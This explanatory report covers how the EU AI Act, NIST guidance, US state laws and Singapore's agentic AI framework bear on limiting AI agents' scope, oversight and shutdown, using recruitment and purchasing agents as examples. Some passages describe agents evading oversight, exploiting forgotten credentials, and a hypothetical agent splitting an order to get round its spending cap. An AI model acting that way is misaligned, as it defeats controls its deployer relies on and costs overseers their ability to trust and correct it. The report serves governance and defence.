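The deployer must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has to develop. It may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, and it may refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. It must update anything that changes.

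The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts for a December 2025 report and found that many people working on high-risk AI did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, according to a summary by the EU's asylum agency, EUAA (2025). *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is meant particularly for public authorities and divides the assessment into five phases. Private employers can use it too, and the assessment would help them decide when to suspend their agents.

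### What a breach can cost

Article 99 caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. The last two columns show the maximum for a large company with a turnover of EUR 300 million and a small one with EUR 20 million.

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Maximum, large company | Maximum, small company |
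|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | EUR 35 million | 7% | EUR 35 million | EUR 1.4 million |
| Duties of deployers (Article 26) or providers (Article 16), or disclosure (Article 50) | EUR 15 million | 3% | EUR 15 million | EUR 600,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | EUR 7.5 million | 1% | EUR 7.5 million | EUR 200,000 |

The amendment extended the "whichever is lower" rule to small mid-cap enterprises, which have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The extension does not apply to banned practices.

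Actual fines may be far below these figures. Authorities must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate or negligent, what safeguards the company had and whether it reported the problem itself. A company that suspended its ranking agent within a day and told the authority would have a much stronger case for a lower fine than one that waited for a complaint.

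The fundamental-rights assessment required by Article 27 is not among the duties that carry the 3% maximum fine. Skipping it is still a breach, but each EU country sets its own penalty. A national authority will usually supervise the company, even if the vendor also developed the underlying model and so answers to the AI Office.

### Whether the Act limits scope, spending or running time

The Act limits what a deployer may use a high-risk agent for. The provider sets the agent's intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions confine the agent to ranking external applicants for office jobs, the deployer cannot lawfully use it to choose staff for redundancy.

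But the vendor writes this limit and may write it loosely. For example, "Supports HR teams throughout the employee lifecycle" excludes very little. The limit binds the company, but the agent can still open any file its permissions allow. The Act has no express rule of least privilege for deployers. The closest provisions are the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, which apply to providers. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard for these requirements gives the example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. They also want the controls on an agent's privileges to sit outside the AI model, where the model cannot bypass them.

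The Act does not cap the money, computation, steps or running time of a high-risk agent, or require the deployer to set a cap. The fundamental-rights assessment must describe how long and how often the deployer will use the system, but it does not have to set a maximum. A budget limit can still become legally binding through the vendor's instructions. If they state that customers must not process more than 500 applications in a run, or must leave the step limit at 100, a company that raises either number is no longer using the agent as instructed. This does not apply to the purchasing agent, which is not high-risk.

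The stop provision requires the vendor to make stopping possible, but it does not require anyone to stop the agent, nor does it require an automatic stopping condition. The deployer's only express duty to stop a recruitment agent is the duty to suspend use in Article 26(5). That duty depends on what the company has noticed and concerns use of the system as a whole, so it is poorly suited to a single run that goes wrong while no one is monitoring it.

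However, removing the stop button would be legally risky for the company. If the instructions list the button as an oversight measure, disabling it would breach Article 26(1). Disabling it might also count as a substantial modification, which would make the company the provider.

### Oversight of long chains of actions

Three of the five points in Article 14(4) are about relying on, interpreting and overriding the system's output. This focus on output suits a credit-scoring tool, which takes one application and returns one score for a person to accept or reject. Critics of the Act doubt that it suits agents, which take many steps between the instruction and the result.

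Reviewing the ranking agent's outputs can miss an error made at the start of the run. Suppose the agent wrongly infers from the job description that applicants need five years of unbroken employment, then applies this criterion to all 3,000 CVs. Parents who took time off will be near the bottom of the list, but a recruiter who checks any one score will find it plausible. Reviewing every step is impractical too, because at ten steps per applicant there would be 30,000 steps to check.

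Nannini and colleagues also warn that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, may learn to evade oversight, and that its behaviour may drift while it is in use. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if nobody can trace its drift.

They nevertheless think Article 14 can work for agents, because it requires oversight to match the system's autonomy and context and does not prescribe a single method. They propose setting the level of oversight for each action. The provider first classifies what the agent does at four levels: the domain (recruitment), the business process (screening), the type of decision (rejecting an applicant) and the individual action (sending this email to this person). Each action inherits a risk rating from the levels above it. While the agent runs, software combines that rating with live information,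 such as the model's confidence and who will be affected, to determine how closely a person needs to be involved. Reading a CV might need no approval, while rejecting an applicant might need a recruiter's consent. If the agent has little confidence in the rejection, it might go to a senior recruiter.

The Act's text supports this reply better than the critics acknowledge. Overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation and interrupt it, and both concern the whole run. A vendor that let recruiters review only the final ranking would struggle to show that they could oversee the agent effectively.

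The proposal should prevent many harmful final actions, but it might not catch the misread job description, because reading a job description looks harmless. The agent's confidence would not help either, since it may be high despite the mistake. The company could prevent this failure by having a recruiter approve the agent's criteria before it scores anyone. That takes a few minutes and protects all 3,000 applicants, but only if someone has anticipated the failure. It therefore makes sense to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, as Nannini and colleagues recommend to providers. This is manageable for a recruitment agent with five or six functions but would be much harder for a general office agent.

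### Unfinished standards on oversight and logging

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into something an engineer can build and test. Once a reference to such a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't must show on its own that it meets those requirements.

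The main standard here is the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. A supporting draft, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, specifies which events a system should record so that others can audit and trace its behaviour. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that prEN 18229-1 had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. By then, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. These bodies have already missed deadlines, so vendors should not rely on that date.

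The standards also depend on one another. For example, the risk management standard, which had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration, is likely to refer to the oversight standard for specific safeguards. A vendor that follows only the oversight standard will not have covered the rest of the Act's requirements.

It is unclear how much the finished standards will help with agents. The Future Society, a think tank, concluded that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful, and point out that the standards bodies have publicly recognised agents as a distinct challenge. Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right because most of the drafts are confidential. Even Nannini and colleagues had to infer from the Act what a standard on oversight would need to contain.

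Even a finished standard would create no presumption that a deployer has met Article 26, because the standards cover system design and the provider's processes. The company would still have to show that it had trained its recruiters, kept the logs and suspended the agent when it should have. Before buying, it can at least ask the vendor to stop the agent during a test run, then check which emails have gone out.

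## Using NIST's documents and knowing when they bind

While the European standards for high-risk systems remain unfinished, a company can use the method in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is free and covers all kinds of AI systems. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that many organisations already use it as the main guide for their AI governance. But NIST wrote it before businesses commonly used agents, and by early December 2026 it had not finished a version for agents. A company has to adapt the general text itself and find out whether a law or contract requires it to follow the framework.

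### Four functions and no checklist

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each contains numbered outcomes, such as Govern 1.6, which calls for an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. The organisation chooses how to achieve each outcome.

Under Govern, the company would name a manager responsible for the purchasing agent, train the staff who work with it and add it to the inventory of AI systems. Under Map, it would write down what the agent is for, whom its mistakes would affect and how much risk is acceptable, then decide whether to use an agent at all. Under Measure, it would test the agent before launch and regularly afterwards, perhaps with 200 dummy orders that include some wrong prices. Manage covers how the company acts on the results, including responding to incidents and switching the agent off.

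NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern and then move to Map, but they may work in any order. They should also repeat the work when something changes. If the company later lets its agent hire freelance designers, for example, the original mapping no longer describes the agent's purpose or the people it affects.

Organisations may choose which of the framework's outcomes to adopt, and they set their own risk tolerance. One company could therefore follow the framework with a limit of EUR 500 per order and another with a limit of EUR 50,000. Deployers can learn little from a vendor's assurance that its agent "follows NIST" unless the vendor lists the outcomes it has adopted and shows evidence for each.

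### Scope, oversight and switching off

Three outcomes matter most for limiting an agent. The first is Map 3.3, which reads "Targeted application scope is specified and documented". The company might write that its agent buys office supplies from one approved catalogue, in orders of up to EUR 500, and does not hire anyone. That document would satisfy the outcome even if the agent's account could open every supplier contract in the company, so somebody still has to turn the written limits into permissions. The document is still worth writing, because engineers need to know what the agent is not allowed to do before they can block it.

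Map 3.5 calls for processes for human oversight to be "defined, assessed, and documented". A related outcome, Govern 3.2, calls for clear roles where people and AI systems work together. Neither specifies an approval checkpoint, a number of cases to review or the powers a reviewer needs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more demanding, as it requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to override and interrupt it. A company that has recruiters review the ranking agent's work but never checks whether they notice its mistakes does not fully meet Map 3.5, because it has not assessed its oversight.

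The closest thing to a stop control is Manage 2.4, which Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reproduces. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results do not fit their intended use. For the purchasing agent, superseding could mean going back to manual orders, and disengaging could mean cutting its link to the payment system while it continues to compare prices. Deactivating would mean ending the run and cancelling the agent's credentials.

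Manage 2.4 also requires that responsibilities be "assigned and understood". A company has not achieved this outcome if its agent runs at night while the only person allowed to stop it is asleep, even if it has a mechanism for stopping the agent.

Under the framework, the company decides when it must shut an agent down. NIST's companion Playbook offers voluntary suggestions, and EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* includes the one for Manage 2.4, which is to apply protocols, resources and metrics to such decisions. The company could decide, for instance, to suspend the agent after three refused payments within an hour and keep it suspended until someone has looked at it. Measure 2.6 adds that a system should be able to fail safely, and that its safety metrics should reflect response times to failures. The company also decides what response time is acceptable.

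### What the Generative AI Profile assumed

A profile applies the framework's functions and outcomes to a particular setting, application or technology. The most relevant one for agents is the Generative AI Profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024), which shares its main title with the framework. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions, organized by the framework's outcomes. NIST wrote it under a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the profile was always voluntary and NIST still publishes it.

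Some of the profile's suggestions are more concrete than the framework. *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, by tagcai, counts five suggestions under Govern 3.2. One is to define acceptable uses for different arrangements of people and AI, such as chatbots and decision-making tasks. Under Manage 2.4, the profile recommends setting specific criteria for deactivating a system and reviewing them regularly. A deployer can apply both suggestions to an agent with almost no changes.

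The profile's account of risk fits agents less well. It describes confabulation, the confident production of false content, as dangerous because users may believe the content and act on it, but an agent can act on false content itself. If a chatbot invents a bulk discount, an employee can check the price before ordering, whereas the purchasing agent may have ordered 40 cartons of toner by the time anybody reads its reasoning.

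Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) reports that, under NIST's profile, generative AI may warrant more human review, tracking, documentation and management oversight than other software. The profile also recognizes that reviewers can rely too much on these systems, listing automation bias and over-reliance among its risks. But extra review reduces the advantage of a system that can work without a person directing each step.

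These gaps are partly deliberate. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, and its suggested actions deal mainly with governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. Controlling a system's actions while it runs was not one of these four priorities.

### How far the work on agents has come

NIST's newer documents use "SI" where its older ones use "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Federal agencies must now use the new term, but NIST has not changed its earlier publications. An "SI agent" in a NIST document can therefore be an ordinary AI agent, and a search only for "AI" will miss the latest drafts.

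NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research into agent security and identity. The announcement promised guidelines in the months ahead, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) calls them voluntary. The initiative is a programme of work, so deployers have nothing in it to comply with yet.

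CAISI had already issued a request for information on agent security in January. According to Pillsbury's summary, it covered threats specific to agents, human supervision, access controls, secure development and monitoring. The request contained questions, not recommendations, and closed on 9 March.

According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most frequent concrete requests in the answers from industry and researchers included a profile or overlay for agents and a deterministic layer to enforce policy, in effect a platform limit. Princeton argued in its filing that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which today's agents do not reach. If the 99.9% figure applied to each action, a purchasing agent that took 1,000 actions a day would still make about one mistake daily.

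Other drafts cover related subjects. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that adapts NIST's separate cybersecurity framework to AI. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, according to AgentScout's *NIST Releases AI RMF Critical Infrastructure Profile Draft* (2026). On 9 November NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and ways to counter them. It should help a security team decide what to test, but it does not set limits.

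| Text or project | Date | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | Final; NIST is revising it |
| Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | Final |
| Control overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems | Proposed August 2025 | Plan |
| Request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Closed consultation |
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | 5 February 2026 | Draft; comments closed 2 April |
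| AI Agent Standards Initiative | 17 February 2026 | Plan |
| Profile for critical infrastructure | April 2026 | Plan, in a concept note |
| Key practices on incidents involving agents | October 2026 | Finished version 1.0 |
| Classification of attacks on agentic systems | 9 November 2026 | Draft; comments close 18 December |

### Giving an agent its own identity

A company cannot properly limit an agent's access if its systems cannot tell the agent from the employee who started it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratories, but the paper is still a draft, published to collect ideas.

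One of its questions is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what actions it will need to take. With ordinary software, a developer can list the files and services the program will use. The purchasing agent, however, may need a delivery calendar on Tuesday that it did not need on Monday. If the company grants access to everything the agent might need, it hardly restricts the agent at all, but if it grants only what the agent needed last week, the agent will keep failing or asking for permission.

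NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, gives practical advice ahead of the guide. An agent should have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it, and should not use an employee's password. Its access tokens should be short-lived and cover a narrow range of actions. The post also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. Restricting the purchasing agent's account is therefore not enough if the company leaves an administrator's password in a shared file.

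The same post has a good argument against requiring approval for everything. Attackers sometimes flood a user with login prompts until the user accepts one to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking for permission can similarly train people to click "allow". NIST points to "flight plans" as one possible remedy, in which a person consents to a planned set of actions at once. This would suit routine orders from a known supplier, but would be less useful when a task turns out midway to require something outside the plan.

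*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. As of the August post, NIST was still working out where further guidance was needed.

### From least privilege to a scope limit

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The controls are general, and many contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. An overlay adapts them to one kind of system by selecting the relevant controls, explaining how they apply and sometimes filling in the blanks.

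NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one that would cover single agents and one that would cover systems of several agents. Digital Health Insights gives company copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents. By 20 October 2026, NIST had posted only an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and nothing for the two agent overlays. The predictive AI overlay may also interest the owner of the ranking agent, since Digital Health Insights lists CV screening among predictive uses.

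Least privilege is control AC-6 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which include agents. But AC-6 does not explain what counts as access when a model can call tools, or what counts as an assigned task when the agent chooses its own steps.

A single-agent overlay could settle both points. It might state that each agent needs its own account, that every tool counts as a form of access, and that the deployer must list the permitted tools, data and actions before the first run. The company would then specify that its purchasing agent may read the approved catalogue, check stock and create an order. An engineer would set the agent's account to refuse any other request, such as one to change a supplier's bank details. This would turn a general principle into a scope limit that the model could not override by rewording its requests, although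 a software flaw might still let a forbidden request through.

Other controls could become limits on how long an agent runs and how much computation it uses. The right-hand column below shows what an overlay might lead to, but NIST has not drafted any of it.

| Control | General requirement | Possible setting for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Only the access needed for assigned tasks | Read the catalogue, check stock, create orders |
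| AC-12, session termination | End a user's session automatically when preset conditions occur | End the run when the supplier confirms the order, or after 100 steps |
| SC-6, resource availability | Allocate resources by priority, quota or other controls | A daily quota of computing time |

NIST would need to make an explicit decision about the second row, because an agent's run is not obviously a "user's session". The third control is meant to stop one process from starving the others of resources, but a quota that does this would also limit a company's computing bill.

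No control in the catalogue caps how much money a process may spend. This is unsurprising because the overlays are about keeping information confidential, accurate and available. An agent could order 900 chairs through the proper channel without compromising the security of any company information.

### No budget limits in the framework either

None of the framework's outcomes limits an agent's spending, computation, steps or running time. The "resources required to manage AI risks" in Manage 2.1 are the staff and money a company devotes to managing risk, not what its agent uses. Measure 2.12 calls for an assessment of environmental impact. A company might record its agent's computing use for that assessment, but would not have to limit it.

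A company can still use the framework to justify its own cap. Map 3.2 calls for documenting the potential costs of errors, and Map 1.5 calls for setting risk tolerances. Suppose the finance director decides that a malfunctioning purchasing agent must not cost the company more than EUR 20,000 a month. That figure is a risk tolerance, and the payment system can enforce it. Because the company sets the figure itself, an auditor using the framework can ask how it was chosen but cannot call it too high by any NIST standard.

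### The practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is the newest finished text and gives the plainest advice on limits. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and states that it may also apply to deployers of such agents. Its advice on preparation takes little effort to follow, and most of that advice suits ordinary agents too.

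The three agencies apply least privilege to sensitive information, systems and tools. They also want instructions that state the task's scope and restrictions, network access limited to a list of permitted destinations where possible, and mechanisms to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. Organisations should expect agents to often find and exploit badly configured systems, which is a good reason not to rely on written instructions alone. The preparatory controls do not include a spending cap or a maximum running time.

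The text also defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unauthorised financial transactions can qualify. Suppose the purchasing agent has to buy a chair for EUR 900 and gets round its limit by persuading the supplier to bill it as two orders of EUR 450. The agent has defeated a control, so this is a control incident if the action is significant enough. If the agent had been following instructions that an attacker hid on the supplier's web page, the definition would not apply, because it excludes actions that an adversary directed. The company would probably have a cybersecurity incident instead.

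Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST in March that existing definitions of an incident did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The new definition largely fixes this. Deployers can use it to check whether their monitoring works, since a system that looks only for intruders would miss the two chair orders.

### Federal agencies and their suppliers

NIST's security controls already bind much of the US government. Federal law requires agencies to protect their information systems, and FIPS 200, a compulsory NIST standard for agencies, requires them to use controls from SP 800-53. National security systems follow separate rules. An agency that gives an AI agent far more access than the agent needs may already be in breach, even without an overlay. A company that sells agencies a cloud-based agent usually meets the same controls through FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation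 programme for cloud services.

No compulsory standard requires agencies to use the AI Risk Management Framework. M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, governs agencies' use of AI. It sets its own minimum practices and does not make the framework compulsory. These practices apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. If the system does not meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it.

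Whether an agency must follow these practices depends on how its use of an agent affects people, as under the EU AI Act. An agency would almost certainly have to follow them if it used an agent to rank job applicants, but probably not if it used one to buy printer paper. The memorandum sets no numerical limit on spending or steps.

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers the purchase of AI, and agencies pass its requirements on to suppliers through their contracts. In December 2025, M-26-04 added contract requirements on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of large language models, but these requirements have little to do with limiting what agents do. M-25-22 and the memorandum it accompanies, both issued in April 2025, replaced two memoranda from the year before, so a supplier should check which versions are current when a tender opens.

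Private customers can also write NIST's texts into contracts, with or without requiring a private certificate that maps to them. A clause requiring a supplier to "follow the NIST AI RMF" is hard to enforce because the framework lets the supplier choose its own outcomes. A better clause names the outcome and the proof required. For example, it could cite Manage 2.4, require the supplier to halt any run within 60 seconds of a request, and require a demonstration every quarter. Pillsbury also expects NIST's work on agents to influence supervisors in regulated sectors such as finance, although none of it is binding regulation.

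### State laws that refer to NIST

Some US states give companies a legal reason to follow the framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

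If the company used its ranking agent to hire for an office in Austin, this defence might help it, but NIST paperwork alone would not be enough. The company would have to find the problem itself. Because the Act refers to the latest version of the profile, what counts as compliance can change whenever NIST publishes an update. The profile remains voluntary in Texas, since ignoring it is not itself a violation, but the defence makes following it more valuable.

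Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 goes a little further for deployers whose AI systems control critical infrastructure. They must have a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar standard. They only have to consider the framework when writing the policy, not follow it.

Colorado shows why a company should look up the current statute before relying on a summary. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, judged deployers' risk management against NIST's framework and offered a defence to companies that followed the framework and corrected their own violations. The legislature postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026, before it had applied. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies therefore cannot rely on the 2024 defence.

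A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge some state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a company still has to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

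## Limiting an agent under Singapore's framework

NIST's control overlays for agents are still only planned, but Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* already guides deployers from choosing a task for an agent to shutting the agent down. A company outside Singapore can follow the same procedure, including for a purchasing agent.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the first version of the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published the current version, 1.5, on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. It draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and keeps the original four parts: assessing and bounding risks, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and the responsibilities of end users.

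A company that based its policy on the January version should check several additions. IMDA added two risk factors (the complexity of the system and the use of third-party agents) and a discussion of what can go wrong when several agents interact. It also added advice on choosing between types of controls, measuring whether human reviewers are paying attention, and managing changes to a running agent. The case studies are also new and contain nearly all the framework's numbers.

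### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A company can restrict each separately. For example, a software agent might be allowed to search and read any file but not change any. Another might be able to edit files and browse the web, but only with a person's approval at each step.

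The purchasing agent would have a small action-space if its only tools were a catalogue search, a stock check and an order form, and a much larger one if the company gave it a browser to use suppliers' websites. IMDA warns that such a "computer use agent" can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser. That might include opening an account with a new supplier and accepting terms that nobody at the company has read.

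The framework describes four levels of human involvement. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together, and the agent asks for approval before significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, the agent asks only at critical steps or after failures, for instance before a payment over a set amount. At the highest level, it never asks, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The third level suits the purchasing agent best, because an employee who had to approve every small purchase would save little effort compared with ordering the items directly.

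### Assessing the purchasing agent's risk

The first step is to decide whether to use an agent at all. IMDA notes that some tasks are better suited to a deterministic workflow, which follows fixed rules and always treats the same input the same way. For example, a script is enough if the company only ever reorders the same paper from the same supplier.

For other tasks, the company assesses impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). IMDA lists five factors for each. Access to external systems is on both lists, because an agent can disrupt or leak data to an outside system and can also pick up malicious instructions from one. A first assessment of the purchasing agent, before the company sets any limits beyond its spending caps, might look like this:

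| | Factor | Purchasing agent | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance of error | A wrong order wastes up to EUR 500 | Moderate |
| Impact | Sensitive data | Sees supplier prices and little personal data | Low |
| Impact | Effect on external systems | Sends orders and price requests to suppliers | Moderate |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Creates orders, with only a few tools | Moderate |
| Impact | Reversibility | Each order creates a contract, but suppliers take most goods back | Moderate |
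| Likelihood | Autonomy | Decides when to buy and from whom | High |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Compares prices easily, judges substitutes less easily | Moderate |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | Reads web pages that outsiders control | High |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | The company built the agent on another developer's model | Moderate |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Works alone | Low |

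The table suggests the company should first reduce the agent's exposure to outside web pages. Confining the agent to one approved catalogue would do this and also leave it fewer suppliers to choose from. Lowering the cap from EUR 500 to EUR 400 would achieve much less.

IMDA lists the factors but gives no scale or weights for them, and no score above which a company should abandon the idea. Two managers could therefore fill in the same table and disagree about the result. The company also has to decide for itself whether the risk left after it sets its limits is tolerable.

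### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, an enterprise automation company based in Singapore, has a simpler method that other companies could copy. Before replacing its IT ticketing system with an agent, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores determined how much the agent was allowed to do.

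| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, corrections to data mappings | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

The switch took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. IMDA gives no error rate for the agent, so these figures don't show how safe the arrangement is. The percentages also depend on the tickets Dayos receives, so a company with riskier work should expect a larger third tier and should not aim for 60% automation.

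The line between tiers can be hard to draw. Dayos puts access requests in the first tier because it considers them fully reversible, but puts changes to permissions in the third, even though granting access usually means changing a permission. The company can withdraw the access later, but by then the person may have read a confidential file, such as one listing salaries. A reviewer audits a sample of first-tier tickets biweekly, so access granted by mistake could go unnoticed until the next audit, or longer if the sample misses it.

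The purchasing agent could have similar tiers. It might reorder familiar items for up to EUR 200 by itself, but need approval for new products and for anything between EUR 200 and EUR 500. It would be unable to add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details, because a mistake there could send every later payment to a fraudster.

### Tools, autonomy and area of impact

After the assessment, IMDA advises organisations to consider three kinds of limits. Limits on tools and systems apply least privilege, so a coding assistant that already has up-to-date documentation may not need a general web search. Dividing agents by function also helps, because an IT helpdesk agent with no connection to the HR system cannot leak salary data from it.

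Deployers usually limit an agent's autonomy by requiring it to follow a standard operating procedure. The purchasing agent might have to check the stock and compare at least two offers before creating an order. The bank OCBC uses stricter limits for agents that draft memos on where private banking customers' wealth comes from. People make all the decisions, and each agent performs one narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it.

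Limits on the area of impact contain the damage when an agent malfunctions. They include having a way to take the agent offline and running it in a closed environment with little network access. The drug company MSD, for example, confines agents built into its vendors' software to that software by default, because their behavior across several platforms may be untested. A separate account that never holds more than the month's EUR 20,000 would similarly limit the damage the purchasing agent could do.

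For all these limits, the framework prefers access controls to prompts. IMDA recommends deterministic limits in general, and especially for riskier actions. If the agent must check the stock before ordering, the company should program the software to keep the order form locked until the check is complete. A model may not follow a prompt, and different users write prompts differently, so ten departments with ten purchasing agents could end up with ten versions of the same rule.

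Fixed rules, such as a list of banned words, can't catch every form of harmful content, and IMDA accepts that a safeguard based on another AI model may work best for this. The same is probably true of odd purchases. A rule can reject an order above EUR 500, but it takes some judgement to see that an office of 12 people does not need 40 kettles. Where a limit is less reliable, the company should add monitoring or human review to catch what gets through.

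### Identity and borrowed authority

NIST and IMDA both want each agent to have its own identity. Under Singapore's framework, a person, a department or a supervising agent is responsible for that identity, and a central register lists every agent with its permissions. The register is meant to prevent "agent sprawl", in which nobody knows how many agents the organisation has or what they can still do. Logs should also show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user.

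An agent's authority should generally have a specific scope, expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and not be transferable to another agent. The purchasing agent could receive its authority on the first working day of each month and lose it on the last. If everyone forgot about the agent, it would then lose the ability to buy things within a month.

As a rule of thumb, a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Suppose an office manager may approve purchases of up to EUR 300. An agent acting on the manager's authority should also stop at EUR 300, even if the company's general limit for the agent is EUR 500. Otherwise the manager could get round the EUR 300 limit by asking the agent to make the purchase.

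This rule sets the maximum authority an agent may have, and the right level is often much lower. A finance director who can approve payments of EUR 1 million has no reason to give that authority to an agent that buys toner. The rule is also hard to apply when one agent serves many people. IMDA acknowledges that current systems have difficulty with agents that act for users with different permissions, or that create other agents and delegate work to them.

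One case study shows how to test an agent's access limits. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that answers questions from company data. The consultancy Knovel checked seven user accounts against four areas of the business. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages, for instance by using an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those authorised users received.

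### Approval checkpoints

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own checkpoints. A company can follow this guidance and still set a payment threshold for its purchasing agent, because the framework describes agents that ask for approval only before payments above a predefined amount. A stricter reading would require approval for every order the agent places, since the framework elsewhere lists making payments as an example of an irreversible action. A company that sets a threshold should therefore record why it chose that amount.

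An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. A manager learns more from "Four desk lamps, EUR 480, 60% above the last price paid" than from two pages of the agent's notes. For complicated tasks, it may be better to let the person edit the plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason for the decision, which makes it harder to approve a request without thinking.

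Tencent, the Chinese technology company, varies how long approvals last in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a given command can be permanent for a project. This saves engineers from repeatedly approving the same action, but a permanent approval may later cover something the engineer didn't foresee. CodeBuddy therefore asks again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

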